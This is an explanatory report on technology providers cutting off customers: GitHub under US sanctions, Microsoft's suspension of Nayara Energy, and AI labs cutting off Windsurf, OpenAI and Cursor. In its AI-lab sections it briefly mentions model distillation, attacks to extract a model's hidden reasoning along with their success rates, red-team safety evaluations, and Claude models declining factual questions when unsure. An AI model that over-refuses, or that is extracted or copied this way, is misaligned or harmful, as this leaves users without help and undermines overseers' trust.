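| Cuba | Private and paid services blocked | Generally open |
| Crimea | Private and paid services blocked | Private and paid services blocked |
| Separatist areas of Donetsk and Luhansk | Not listed | Private and paid services blocked |
| North Korea | Private and paid services blocked | No service |

People on the blocked list, and certain government officials, can lose access wherever they live.

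GitHub may restrict users in Donetsk and Luhansk more than OFAC requires. *OFAC Russia Ukraine General License Number 22* points out that OFAC's 2022 general licence for those areas covers internet communications and does not require the service to be free, but GitHub applies the same limits there as in Crimea. It may doubt that a private repository counts as communication, or export controls may prevent it from lifting the limits. For Russia itself, OFAC has removed much of the doubt about what counts as communication with a licence that expressly names "collaboration platforms" and web hosting.

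### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer, a service that pools and redistributes payments to make them hard to trace. On 8 August 2022, the Treasury sanctioned it, alleging that North Korean hackers and others had used it to launder more than $7 billion. Within hours, a GitHub page that had hosted its code showed only an error message, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash’s Accounts Are Disabled After US Sanctions* (2022). GitHub also removed the main developers' accounts, EFF reported, although the Treasury had not named anyone involved with the mixer.

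GitHub had to decide what the name "Tornado Cash" covered, rather than where users lived, and OFAC's listing was ambiguous. Tornado Cash was both a working service and published software that people could study without sending money through the service. EFF asked OFAC to clarify the listing and represented a computer science professor who wanted to publish the code.

GitHub had good reason to remove material before asking whether it had to, because a company risks breaking sanctions law if it leaves too much online but mainly risks complaints if it removes too much. On 13 September, OFAC said that Americans could generally put Tornado Cash's code online, discuss it and teach it without violating the sanctions, according to Ropes & Gray's *OFAC Issues FAQs to Clarify Tornado Cash Sanctions*. The Block's *GitHub restores Tornado Cash's code in 'read-only' mode* reported that GitHub then restored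 the repositories, but only in "read-only" form. Anyone could read the code again, but developers could not use those repositories to change it.

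## Why did Microsoft suspend Nayara Energy and then restore it?

Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner whose largest shareholders include Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara, and within days Microsoft suspended the refiner's email, Teams messaging and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi. Microsoft restored everything on 30 July, shortly before a hearing, so no court decided whether the suspension was lawful.

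GitHub, an American company, had restricted its users under US law. Microsoft is also American, but the sanctions on Nayara were European, and the government of India, where Nayara is based, does not recognise them.

### The refiner and its owners

Nayara, formerly Essar Oil, runs a refinery at Vadinar, in the western Indian state of Gujarat. The refinery can process 400,000 barrels of crude oil a day, about 8% of India's refining capacity. Nayara also has about 7% of the country's petrol stations. In the first seven months of 2025, 72% of the crude that reached Vadinar was Russian, according to S&P Global (2025).

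Rosneft and an investment company called Kesani Enterprises each own 49.13% of Nayara. PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* named Kesani's owners as the Russian investment group United Capital Partners and a subsidiary of Mareterra, an Italian-led group. News reports therefore often call Nayara majority Russian-owned, although no single Russian company has a majority. Rosneft says it does not control Nayara and that an independent board runs it.

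EU officials took a different view of who controls the refinery. When the EU announced the sanctions on 18 July, its foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called Vadinar "the biggest Rosneft refinery in India" (Financial Express, *Sanctions on Rosneft's India refinery*, 2025). Rosneft (2025) called the sanctions unjustified and illegal.

### From suspension to restoration

Microsoft stopped serving Nayara on Tuesday 22 July, according to sources quoted in Reuters' *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner Nayara takes Microsoft to court over outage* (2025). A PTI story published by Rediff, *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025), dated the suspension to Monday 28 July. The earlier date is more likely, because Nayara's lawyers were already taking a judge through the contract on 28 July. The outage would then have lasted about eight days, rather than the two implied by PTI's date.

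Nayara said Microsoft had acted "without prior notice, consultation or recourse". By 22 July the sanctions had been public for four days, so Nayara could have expected suppliers based in the EU to leave, but it had less reason to expect an American company to do so.

Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to have Microsoft continue the service while the case was pending. Nobody appeared for Microsoft at the first hearing. In his order of 28 July in *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025), Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav did not grant the request and only issued a notice calling Microsoft to a hearing two days later. Microsoft restored email, Teams and the other services at 10 a.m. on the day of that hearing.

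Nayara credited the court's "prompt intervention" for the restoration. The judge had not ordered Microsoft to do anything, but the timing supports Nayara's account, since Microsoft would have had to defend the suspension that day and may have preferred not to. But Microsoft also cited "ongoing discussions with the European Union towards service continuity" in a statement quoted in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*. Officials may have reassured Microsoft that it could keep serving Nayara, or Microsoft may have restored service while it was still asking.

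### How EU sanctions could bind Microsoft

The Council of the EU's Implementing Regulation 2025/1476, dated 18 July, added names to a sanctions list that the EU created in 2014 over threats to Ukraine's territory. EU regulations apply in every member state without national legislation.

Under the asset freeze, anyone the regulation covers must freeze the funds and "economic resources" of companies on the 2014 list, and must not make any more available to them, directly or indirectly. Economic resources include intangible assets that a company could use to obtain money, goods or services. The regulation does not mention email or cloud accounts. To apply it to Nayara's subscription, a lawyer would have to argue that a software licence or an online account is such an asset, which is plausible but not certain.

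The regulation also binds only people inside the EU, EU citizens anywhere in the world, companies set up under a member state's law, and other companies for business they do wholly or partly in the EU. Microsoft Corporation is an American company and Nayara's supplier was its Indian subsidiary, so neither is covered merely because of where it was incorporated. The freeze could still have applied to the service if an Irish or other EU subsidiary supplied part of it, if some of Nayara's data was stored in a European data centre, or if an EU citizen on Microsoft's staff managed the account.

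Microsoft did not say publicly whether any of these applied. A company with engineers and data centres across Europe would struggle to be sure that none of them ever handles a particular customer's account. An oil trader in Dubai can keep a deal outside the EU much more easily.

The penalties also encourage caution. Under a 2024 directive, member states must make serious sanctions breaches a crime and set the maximum fine for companies at no less than 5% of worldwide turnover or, if they prefer a fixed sum, €40 million. Five per cent of Microsoft's turnover would be about $14 billion, far more than it could have earned from one refiner's office software. WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) described the case as an example of how multinational technology companies "choose caution" with sanctioned customers.

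A company can sometimes avoid the choice by getting permission. The 2014 regulation lets EU national authorities authorise some dealings that the freeze would otherwise forbid, much as the US Treasury licensed GitHub to serve Iran. Neither Microsoft nor Nayara mentioned such an authorisation when Microsoft restored service.

### What Nayara argued

Nayara said that Microsoft had withdrawn the service "without any legal requirement to do so under US or Indian law". This seems to have been true in July 2025, but EU law may have bound part of Microsoft. Nayara also complained more broadly that global companies were extending foreign law to countries where it did not apply. The Indian government had made a similar point about the sanctions themselves, saying that India does not subscribe to unilateral sanctions.

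In court, Nayara's lawyers argued that its contract, the Microsoft Business and Services Agreement, did not allow Microsoft to stop the service unilaterally. The court's orders do not quote the contract's terms, so it is difficult to judge how strong this argument was. Even a clause that allowed suspension to comply with the law might not specify which jurisdiction's law.

Nayara also complained that it could not reach "its own data, proprietary tools, and products", although it had paid for its licences in full. The complaint about data is more serious than the one about licences, because a company could get a refund for software and might find a replacement, but it could not replace its own correspondence. Letting Nayara download its old emails would have given it only what it already owned. However, an asset freeze covers property that a sanctioned company already has, so a cautious lawyer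 might have advised Microsoft to keep the data locked too.

AWS had promised to preserve Parler's data and help it move. Nayara confirmed after its service was restored that its data was also intact, but it could not access that data during the suspension.

### What the suspension disrupted

Nayara's employees lost their Outlook email, their Teams accounts and the company files they used for daily work. As a stopgap, Nayara turned to Rediff, a Mumbai company that provides email to businesses. Email is one of the easier services to replace quickly, and employees could write to each other again. But Rediff could not recover old messages or anything else on Microsoft's cloud, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

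The refinery was in trouble at the same time, mostly for other reasons. Within days of the sanctions, shipping lines asked to end their contracts with Nayara, and oil traders became wary of its products. Dunya News reported that at least two tankers did not load fuel at Vadinar as scheduled. Nayara began to run out of tanks to store the fuel it could not ship. The Bridge Chronicle's *Microsoft Halts All Services to Nayara Refinery Amid EU Sanctions* put the refinery's July output at as little as 70% of capacity, compared with more than 100% before the sanctions.

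None of the reports attributes those cutbacks to Microsoft. Hydrocarbon Processing blamed shipowners and the shortage of storage. Nayara's own account of the harm varied. On 28 July its lawyers told the judge that the suspension had "immensely prejudiced" the company, while in its press statement the company spoke only of preventing a "potential disruption" to customers. Two days later Nayara said that no disruption to business continuity remained. The suspension probably made a bad week harder, since Nayara was trying to find ships and buyers without its usual email, but there is no good evidence that it reduced the supply of fuel.

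### A case closed without a ruling

At the Delhi High Court hearing on 30 July, Nayara's lawyers told Justice Kaurav that they no longer needed an urgent order but wanted the main case to continue. He decided not to keep it pending. The court's order that day let Nayara withdraw the petition and file it again if necessary, and left open "all rights and contentions of the parties".

Nayara nevertheless announced that the court had disposed of the petition "in favour of Nayara Energy", and the trade journal WorldECR repeated the claim in its headline, *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). The order does not support that claim. Nayara got its service back, which it needed most, but the court did not find that Microsoft had broken the contract.

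PTI also reported that the judge had directed Microsoft to address any further concerns, but the written order of 30 July contained no such direction. Nayara applied to have the order changed, and on 6 August the Delhi High Court added that Nayara could send Microsoft a list of its grievances, which Microsoft would address.

Even a full hearing might have settled little. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that Nayara had filed its petition under section 9 of India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act. Section 9 lets a court temporarily protect a company whose dispute belongs in arbitration, where private judges appointed by the two sides decide the case. The judge could have ordered Microsoft to keep the service running for a time, but the arbitrators would have made the final decision on the contract.

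### The order against SAP

An Indian court did eventually rule on a similar suspension involving SAP, a German company whose software many large firms use for accounts, orders and invoices. SAP's Indian subsidiary stopped supporting Nayara's SAP system in the same month that Microsoft suspended its own services to Nayara. Nayara lost maintenance, expert help and the keys its developers needed to modify SAP's code. Nayara said it could not install an update for changes to India's goods and services tax, which affected its invoices.

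Nayara sued SAP in September 2025 and at first did no better than it had against Microsoft. Justice Amit Bansal refused urgent relief on 23 September and said he would hear SAP's side before deciding, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*.

Almost a year later, on 21 September 2026, Justice Vikas Mahajan ordered SAP India to resume all the services it had provided before 24 July 2025. According to Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026), he reasoned that the suspension appeared to breach the contract, because Indian law governed it and it expressly gave Indian law priority over conflicting foreign rules. He also held that SAP could not use "these unproven EU sanctions" to argue that performance had become impossible, and he stressed the refinery's importance during an oil crisis that followed the war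 between the United States, Israel and Iran. He refused SAP's request to put the judgment on hold for a few weeks.

SAP had a stronger sanctions argument than Microsoft because its parent company is German and clearly has to obey EU law. It told the court that the parent controlled the services and could face criminal liability if they resumed. Justice Mahajan answered that SAP India was a separate Indian company and that restoring support would cause it "no inconvenience".

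That answer works if SAP India can do the job alone. If SAP India needs updates and engineers from Germany, its parent must choose between helping it obey the Indian court's order and complying with EU law. The Indian court cannot protect the parent from prosecution in Germany.

The order is also provisional. Jha's *EU sanctions cannot override contracts* says the court found the suspension illegal, but the judge had formed only a preliminary view of the contract before a trial. On 18 November 2026, Amar Ujala, a Hindi newspaper, reported an order for Nayara's software support to continue despite the sanctions.

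The ruling makes it more likely that Nayara would have had a good case against Microsoft, but much would depend on whether Microsoft's agreement gave Indian law the same priority. Microsoft's cut-off disrupted Nayara faster than SAP's because it took away services that Nayara used every hour, but that dispute ended in about a week. SAP withdrew support for a system but left it in place, so the damage built up slowly as errors and security flaws went unrepaired, and Nayara waited 14 months for an order.

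The United Kingdom also sanctioned Nayara on 15 October 2025, according to Lursoft's *NAYARA ENERGY LIMITED* (2025), a copy of the British listing. A week later the United States sanctioned Rosneft. US sanctions extend automatically to companies in which sanctioned parties own at least half, and Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara, just under that threshold. A small change in the shareholding could therefore weaken Nayara's argument that American law does not require Microsoft to stop serving it. Nayara's most direct remedy may be to ask the EU to take it off the sanctions list, as the Delhi lawyer Ameeta Duggal suggested to WorldECR (2025) shortly after the EU listed the company.

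### The International Criminal Court prosecutor's email

A few months before the Nayara dispute, Microsoft had faced a similar problem in Europe because of American sanctions. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide, issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. President Trump responded in February 2025 with an executive order that allowed sanctions on the court's officials and named its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, as the first target. This barred American companies from providing services to him.

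In May 2025 the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. It also reported that his British bank accounts had been blocked. Many European officials took the story as proof that the US government could disable an institution in Europe.

In June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the International Criminal Court, Politico reported. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

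The Associated Press had reported that Khan lost his email, and Microsoft denied only that the whole court had lost its service. Both can be true, and Microsoft accepted in its denial that someone had disconnected Khan. It is still disputed who made the decision. Microsoft may have closed the account itself, or the court's administrators may have removed Khan so that Microsoft could lawfully keep serving everyone else. An administrator can disable one user without the provider's help, so the loss of the account does not show which of them acted.

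Microsoft also seems to have had more room for judgement than the text of the order suggests. It told The New York Times that it did not suspend the email of four of the court's judges when the United States sanctioned them in June 2025. The same order covered them, so Microsoft had either changed its reading of the law or found another way to comply. It later made promises to European customers about resisting such orders.

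The court decided to reduce its dependence anyway. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, the German state-owned company Zendis's set of open-source programs for email, documents and video calls. Anyone may run open-source software, so the court could keep it on machines it chose, where no American supplier could disable an account. Microsoft said it valued the court as a customer and that nothing prevented it from continuing to provide the service.

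## Why have AI labs cut off rivals and the tools that rivals buy?

AI labs often compete with their own customers, whereas AWS, GitHub and Microsoft did not compete with the customers they cut off. Many of the labs' customers sell software built on the labs' models, and the labs now sell similar software themselves. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly buying. Later that summer Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude. In August 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop supplying another coding tool, Cursor, because SpaceX had bought it, but changed its mind before the service stopped.

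Windsurf and Cursor are programs for writing code with AI built in. A programmer types a request, the tool sends it to a model along with the relevant code, and the model writes or changes the code. The tool's maker usually pays an AI lab to use the model and charges the programmer a subscription. If the lab cuts off the maker, programmers can sometimes open their own account with the lab, paste the account's key into the tool, and pay the lab separately.

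| | Windsurf, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Stated ground | Preference for lasting partners; scarce computing capacity | Breach of the ban on building competing products | Distrust of Cursor's new owner |
| Notice | Under five days | None reported | 76 days |
| Remaining access | Users' own keys; some capacity from other suppliers | Benchmarking and safety evaluation, by Anthropic's promise | Existing models until the deadline; users' own keys |
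| Effect | Free and trial users lost direct access to Claude 3.x | Staff lost Claude for general work | Newest models withheld, but no shutoff |

### Windsurf and a purchase that never happened

In spring 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May, it gave Windsurf no direct access to them, although the competing tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot got it on the first day, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025). In early June, Anthropic also cut most of Windsurf's supply of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic gave the company less than five days' notice.

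Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because OpenAI was reportedly buying the company, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*. Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of breaking any rule. OpenAI did not own Windsurf, although some headlines said it did, and Anthropic was acting on press reports of a deal that neither OpenAI nor Windsurf had confirmed.

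Kaplan also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and was adding more through Amazon. A shortage would explain why Anthropic had to turn some business away, but not why it chose Windsurf, which had offered to pay for all the capacity it needed. Anthropic also kept serving Windsurf users who brought their own keys. Their requests used capacity too, though probably much less, because fewer people would choose a more expensive route. The shortage may have made Anthropic more willing to drop a customer, but it chose Windsurf because of the expected purchase.

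The Decoder suggested that Anthropic may also have wanted to keep Claude's output from reaching OpenAI. That would be a reasonable concern if OpenAI owned Windsurf, but Anthropic did not need to act on it before the purchase closed.

It is unclear whether Anthropic owed Windsurf the 30 days' notice in its standard terms. Windsurf's own agreement is not public, and a lab can reduce a customer's capacity without ending the contract.

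Windsurf stopped offering Claude 3.x directly to free and trial users, and warned other users that the models might not always be available. It also cut the price of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Windsurf still had some capacity through other companies that sold access to Claude, and it soon found more for the 3.x models, but it lacked Claude 4, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. Users could reach Claude 4 with their own keys, but several told TechCrunch that this was more expensive and complicated. Windsurf said it was worried that Anthropic's conduct would "harm many in the industry, not just Windsurf".

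OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf collapsed on 11 July. Press reports mostly blamed a disagreement over Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, not the loss of Claude. Google then hired Mohan and some of his colleagues and paid about $2.4 billion, partly for a licence to Windsurf's technology. Three days later Cognition, the company behind Devin, agreed to buy the rest of the company and announced that Windsurf again had full access to the latest Claude models.

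It is unclear how much business Windsurf lost in those six weeks. Techzine put its annual revenue at $100 million in April, while Cognition put it at $82 million in July. The two companies may have counted differently, and by July customers also had the failed sale and the departure of Windsurf's leaders to worry about. Windsurf lost its supply because of a sale that was never completed, and its customers had no say in the sale or the cutoff.

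### Anthropic revokes OpenAI's access

On 1 August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to its API that week because OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product or service, including training competing AI models.

Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, before the launch of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August. Wired's sources said OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with OpenAI's own models at coding and creative writing. OpenAI had also tested how Claude responded to prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. The results could help OpenAI adjust its own models.

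OpenAI answered that evaluating other companies' models was standard in the industry and helped improve safety. It called Anthropic's decision disappointing, given that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

OpenAI defended testing well in its answer but did not address the complaint about Claude Code. An engineer who uses Claude to write software for GPT-5 is helping, fairly literally, to build a competing product. But neither company suggested that OpenAI had trained a model on Claude's answers, which would worry a lab most. Anthropic published no records of OpenAI's use, so outsiders could not tell how much of it was coding and how much was testing.

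Anthropic had a stronger contractual case against OpenAI than the one it had offered against Windsurf. It also had an obvious commercial interest in enforcing the rule just before a competitor's launch. The cutoff probably did only modest harm to OpenAI, which had its own strong models and coding tool.

### The exception for testing

Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. Benchmarking means giving several models the same tasks and comparing their scores. A safety evaluation might check whether a model helps with dangerous requests or deceives its users. Both usually require API access because testers send thousands of prompts automatically and need to know which version of the model answered them.

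Without such an exception, a lab could prevent competitors, its best-equipped critics, from examining its models. Competitors have skilled staff and a strong incentive to find flaws that the maker has missed or played down. On 27 August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published results from tests of each other's models. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests.

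The labs ran their joint tests before Anthropic revoked OpenAI's general access, so the tests show the value of such work but not that the exception worked. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the revocation was unrelated to the tests.

The exception is also hard to define. If OpenAI asks Claude a thousand questions about self-harm, it may learn both where Claude is unsafe and how to improve its own model's answers. Anthropic cannot tell from the prompts what OpenAI will do with the results. It could ask for a description of each test in advance, but Anthropic would then be approving tests of its own model.

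Anthropic made its promise to OpenAI in a statement to the press, which gives other testers no right to access. University researchers and small non-profits have less influence than OpenAI if a lab closes their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that fear of suspension or legal action discourages independent safety research. They proposed that labs commit to protecting researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing flaws. Such a commitment would be more useful than an exception a lab grants after cutting someone off.

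### Cursor and the change-of-control clause

In February 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI, the lab that makes the Grok models. In June, it agreed to buy Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, for $60 billion in shares. Cursor had by then used OpenAI's models for nearly four years. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

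OpenAI relied on a change-of-control clause, which lets one party end a contract if the other is bought. Suppliers ask for such clauses because a purchase can make a trusted customer part of a competitor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explained that the agreement gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a purchase. A time limit protects the customer from a supplier that might otherwise use the sale as a reason to cancel years later. But it also pushes the supplier to decide before it has seen how the new owner behaves.

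OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. Windsurf had received less than a week. Cursor could keep the models it already had until the deadline, but OpenAI would not supply new ones, including its next major model, Astra. Cursor's customers therefore had time to try other models before losing the ones they relied on, though they had not negotiated the contract that gave them that time.

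OpenAI also published a help page on the alternatives. Programmers could use their own OpenAI keys in Cursor, connect through an account with a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, or install an extension for Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Their own keys worked only for chat and for AI agents running on their own computers, not for Cursor's autocomplete, its automatic choice of model, or agents that ran in the background in the cloud. A business that used Cursor mainly for automated work would still have had to switch models.

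### Contract worries or the feud with Musk?

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

OpenAI did not say which term Twitter broke, but linked to a New York Times article from April 2023. Musk had announced in December 2022 that he was pausing OpenAI's access to Twitter's data, which OpenAI had been using to train models. If this is the breach OpenAI meant, Twitter was a supplier cutting off its customer. The episode would be a reason to doubt that Musk's companies keep their promises, but only weak evidence about whether they misuse other companies' models.

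Musk's testimony is better evidence. He admitted in court that xAI had used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, with OpenAI's technology before xAI joined SpaceX, according to press reports summarised by 송 (2026) in *오픈AI, 8월 통보한 그록 빌드 차단 철회…GPT-6 아스트라·솔 6.2 계속 쓴다*. Cursor could have given SpaceX far more material of this kind, because OpenAI's models were answering programmers' requests in Cursor all day. Cursor was also already helping to build a rival model. In July, it and SpaceX's AI unit introduced Grok 4.5, a model for coding and office work, according to Peers in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*.

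Still, the market research firm IDC noted in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. OpenAI was acting on what it feared a new owner would do.

Astra's possible hacking ability gave OpenAI another reason for caution. On 7 August, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. That level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. A lab with such a model has good reason to be careful about which companies distribute it, and OpenAI cited this greater responsibility when it withheld Astra. Its decision to leave the older models in place for another 11 weeks fits that explanation, because it could have given less notice if it had expected SpaceX to start copying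 them at once.

But OpenAI also stood to gain commercially. Codex competes with Cursor, and IDC argued that removing OpenAI's models from Cursor would make Codex a more important place for programmers to get them. The option of using personal keys fits both explanations. It would give OpenAI a direct contract with each programmer, making misuse easier to trace, and a direct relationship with Cursor's customers. But it might not have kept OpenAI's answers away from SpaceX, since they would still have appeared inside Cursor's software.

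The companies' leaders were also enemies. Musk had sued OpenAI for $150 billion, claiming it had betrayed its founding purpose as a non-profit. A few months before OpenAI decided to cut off Cursor, a jury ruled against him because he had sued too late. According to Shah and Kalia in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, Musk responded to the decision by writing "I couldn't care less" and calling OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy.

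The feud probably made OpenAI less willing to trust SpaceX, but a lab can make this kind of decision without a feud. Anthropic had cut off Windsurf over a planned purchase without alleging any past breach by the buyer. OpenAI had stronger evidence for its concerns than Anthropic had offered, and it waited until SpaceX's purchase was complete.

### What happened on 12 November

OpenAI extended its 12 November deadline for cutting off Cursor, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX had renamed Cursor "Grok Build" that week. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

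OpenAI said the agreement added stronger protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies had made the agreement possible. Its announcement did not describe that progress, but 송 connected it to new defences against copying. In OpenAI's own tests, attackers trying to extract a model's hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the newer ones. Neither company published the financial terms.

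The reversal makes OpenAI's stated reason more believable. Musk still owned Cursor, and Codex still competed with it, but OpenAI agreed to supply Cursor once OpenAI had better protection. OpenAI may also have wanted better terms all along and used the deadline to get them, or it may not have wanted to lose the business. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the public evidence doesn't show which are.

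Cursor's main loss was therefore OpenAI's newest models, which it could not supply under its own contract until December. Its customers also spent three months not knowing whether they would need to change their systems. Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, said in August that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of the tool's user traffic. Many people on X did not believe him, and he had a reason to play down the loss. Even if he was right, that 5% could include work for which some customers strongly preferred OpenAI's models. Truell himself complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure".

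The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) pointed out that losing OpenAI's models would have hurt Cursor more in June, because by August it had a parent company with its own models. Windsurf had no such protection when Anthropic reduced its supply, since OpenAI had not yet bought it.

### Why did Anthropic keep supplying Cursor?

Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would increase the computing capacity behind Claude in Cursor. This is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's explanation in 2025, because if selling Claude to OpenAI was odd, selling it to the owner of Grok should have been odd too.

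IDC suggested that Anthropic treated Cursor differently from Windsurf because its wider relationship with SpaceX gave it access to SpaceX's computing capacity. If so, scarce capacity mattered in both cases. Windsurf was using capacity in 2025 that Anthropic could give to someone else, and Cursor's owner was helping to provide capacity in 2026. Anthropic has not confirmed this, but a lab would have good reason to avoid a dispute with a supplier of computing capacity it badly needs.

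SpaceX may also have seemed a less dangerous competitor. The investor Tunguz found that weekly use of xAI's models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell by 90% between its peak in late 2025 and April 2026. But OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and IDC thought programmers in Cursor were using Grok 4.6 more than its reputation suggested. When OpenAI said it was leaving, Anthropic also had a chance to win the work OpenAI's models had been doing.

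A company that builds on a lab's models cannot predict how the lab will treat it just from whether its owner competes with the lab. It also has to consider what else the lab and the owner buy from each other, and those contracts are usually private.

### When the supplier enters the customer's market

Clauses like the one Anthropic used against OpenAI are common, but their scope varies. Anthropic's covers any competing product or service. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement is narrower and mainly forbids customers from using its models' output to develop competing AI models. Google has a similar restriction for its Gemini models, and OpenAI described xAI's terms as similar to its own.

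The labs have a reasonable argument for these clauses. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, and a competitor that could freely train on the model's answers might reproduce some of its abilities for much less. A narrow ban on using those answers to train rival models addresses that problem without affecting most customers.

A ban on all competing products can affect a customer that has done nothing new. Windsurf and Cursor were already selling coding tools when Anthropic entered their market with Claude Code in February 2025. Read literally, the clause could have put them in breach at that point, unless Anthropic had approved what they were doing. Both were large customers, so Anthropic had good commercial reasons not to use the clause against them, and it did not. But it could have chosen to, and a customer in that position may hesitate to complain about prices or service.

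The clause is also a problem for new AI companies. AI now writes much of the software at the leading labs, so a start-up that wants to train its own model would naturally use the best coding tools. But several of the companies that sell these tools restrict such work in their terms. When OpenAI lost access to Claude, it could fall back on its own models, but a start-up might have to use an open-weight model, which its developer cannot switch off.

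A customer with enough bargaining power can ask the lab to limit the ban to model training, exempt products the customer already sells, or promise a long notice period if the lab enters the customer's market. Cursor had negotiated its own contract, which is probably why its users got their 76 days. Smaller customers usually have to accept the standard terms.

Customers can also use several labs' models, as both coding tools did, or develop their own. Tunguz described Cursor as dependent on suppliers that sold competing products, which put pressure on its profits, and saw its deal with SpaceX as a way to reduce that dependence. But a tool maker that develops its own model competes more directly with the labs that supply it. Cursor helped build Grok 4.5 in July 2026, and by the end of August OpenAI had announced that it was leaving Cursor.

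## Are blocks on Chinese-owned firms and model copying about security or competition?

Anthropic has stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies, accused Chinese labs of copying its Claude models, and limited how much its newest models help with building AI. It gave security or safety reasons each time. But these measures also hold back its competitors, so its stated reasons are not enough to show why it acted.

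Some questions help separate security motives from competitive ones. Does the stated risk apply to the customers who lose access? Would a narrower rule have addressed that risk? Does the provider hold itself and its allies to the same rule as its rivals? Does it gain or lose money from the block?

### OpenAI's block on China

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access to its API, and the block began about two weeks later, on 9 July. According to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*, developers had been using the API to reach OpenAI's models even though OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT there and China also blocked the app. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* listed Russia, Iran and Venezuela among the other countries affected.

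OpenAI said only that it was taking extra steps against traffic from regions it did not support. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) found no clear trigger, although a month earlier OpenAI had said it had cut off at least five covert influence operations. Blocking every developer in China would have been a very broad response to those operations. The block also helped competitors, since Alibaba and Zhipu AI promptly invited OpenAI's customers to switch. OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason for the block, but it also named no specific risk, so nobody could judge whether a narrower one would have been enough.

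The policy also caused trouble for developers elsewhere. The Decoder described one who received a warning from OpenAI but could not tell which of several API keys had triggered it. After repeated questions, OpenAI's support team said that the traffic, about 5% of the total, came from China or Hong Kong.

OpenAI's block depended on where requests came from, so a Chinese company could still become a customer through a subsidiary in Singapore.

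### Anthropic's ownership rule

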